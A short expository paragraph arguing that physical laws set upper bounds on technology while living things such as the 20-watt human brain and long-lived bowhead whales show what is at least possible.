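Physical laws set upper bounds on what technology can achieve, but the practical limits could be far lower. Living things provide lower bounds, because whatever they do must be possible. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so machines with human abilities need not use the power of a data centre. Bowhead whales can live for about 200 years, so a mammal's body need not wear out within a century. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate where the practical limits lie between these bounds.
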